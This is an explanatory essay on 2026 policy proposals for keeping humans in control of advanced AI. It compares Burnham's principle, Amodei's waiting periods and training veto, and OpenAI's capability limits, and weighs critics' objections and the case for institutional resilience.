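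In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He proposed four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks, independent experts can check their work, and AI serves good purposes. Britain will seek agreement on a "Manchester Compact" when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham's principle doesn't specify which decisions humans must control, so a government could endorse it without changing who makes any decision.

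Amodei outlined legislation that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, and would let the government block risky training. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The waiting periods limit what a new model may do, but the power to block training mainly shifts a decision from a company to the state. It limits machines only to the extent that AI would otherwise run the training.

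Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to preserve human agency while continuing to build smarter AI. A developer could pass each limit only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. Hatz traces the same idea in other AI proposals to nuclear power regulation.

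| Proposal | Closest form of boundary rule | What triggers it | Who lets the work continue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnham's principle | None exactly; it resembles meaningful human control | Nothing specific | Not stated |
| Amodei's waiting period | Automatic halt | A company finishes a much stronger model | Nobody, if it ends after a set time like Anthropic's own |
| Amodei's power to block training | Approval rule, or a veto if training may start without permission | Training that looks too risky | A government |
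| OpenAI's capability limits | Automatic halt combined with an approval rule | A model reaches an agreed threshold | Whoever judges the safeguards |

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity may be a fair guide to ability, but it does not measure authority, which even a very simple program can have. OpenAI comes closer to a rule about authority when it says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

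### Too weak, self-serving or beside the point

Many critics think the companies have offered too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and wants the car to stop. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models might follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, so investors do not seem to have expected the pledge to cost much.

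Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming only if the talks failed. The disagreement is largely about how long it will take to learn how to control superintelligent AI. A domestic delay might be enough if it takes a year or two, but if it takes ten, no delay that one country could sustain alone would help much.

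Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls OpenAI's plan a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, since the limits can move. Constantin notes that the plan does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* doubts that the leading developers can easily agree on how to slow down together.

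Critics on the opposite side charge regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves, for example by imposing costs that smaller competitors cannot bear. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this charge against Amodei's November plan, according to Axios. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the accusation was not new. A rich company could more easily afford mandatory audits and resident evaluators. But a waiting period that applies only to the strongest models would mainly hold back the leaders and give others time to catch up. A company's motive for proposing a rule is a good reason to examine the details, but it does not show that the rule is bad.

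In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. Their priorities are reforming institutions and strengthening society's resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks.

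Robodebt supports their view, since no limit on capability would have stopped a program that did simple arithmetic. Resilience is a weaker answer to decisions that nobody can reverse, such as a nuclear launch. Resilience also takes time to build. The AI Security Institute told Burnham that it was highly uncertain but believed AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". If that is right, a waiting period would complement stronger institutions by giving them time to develop.
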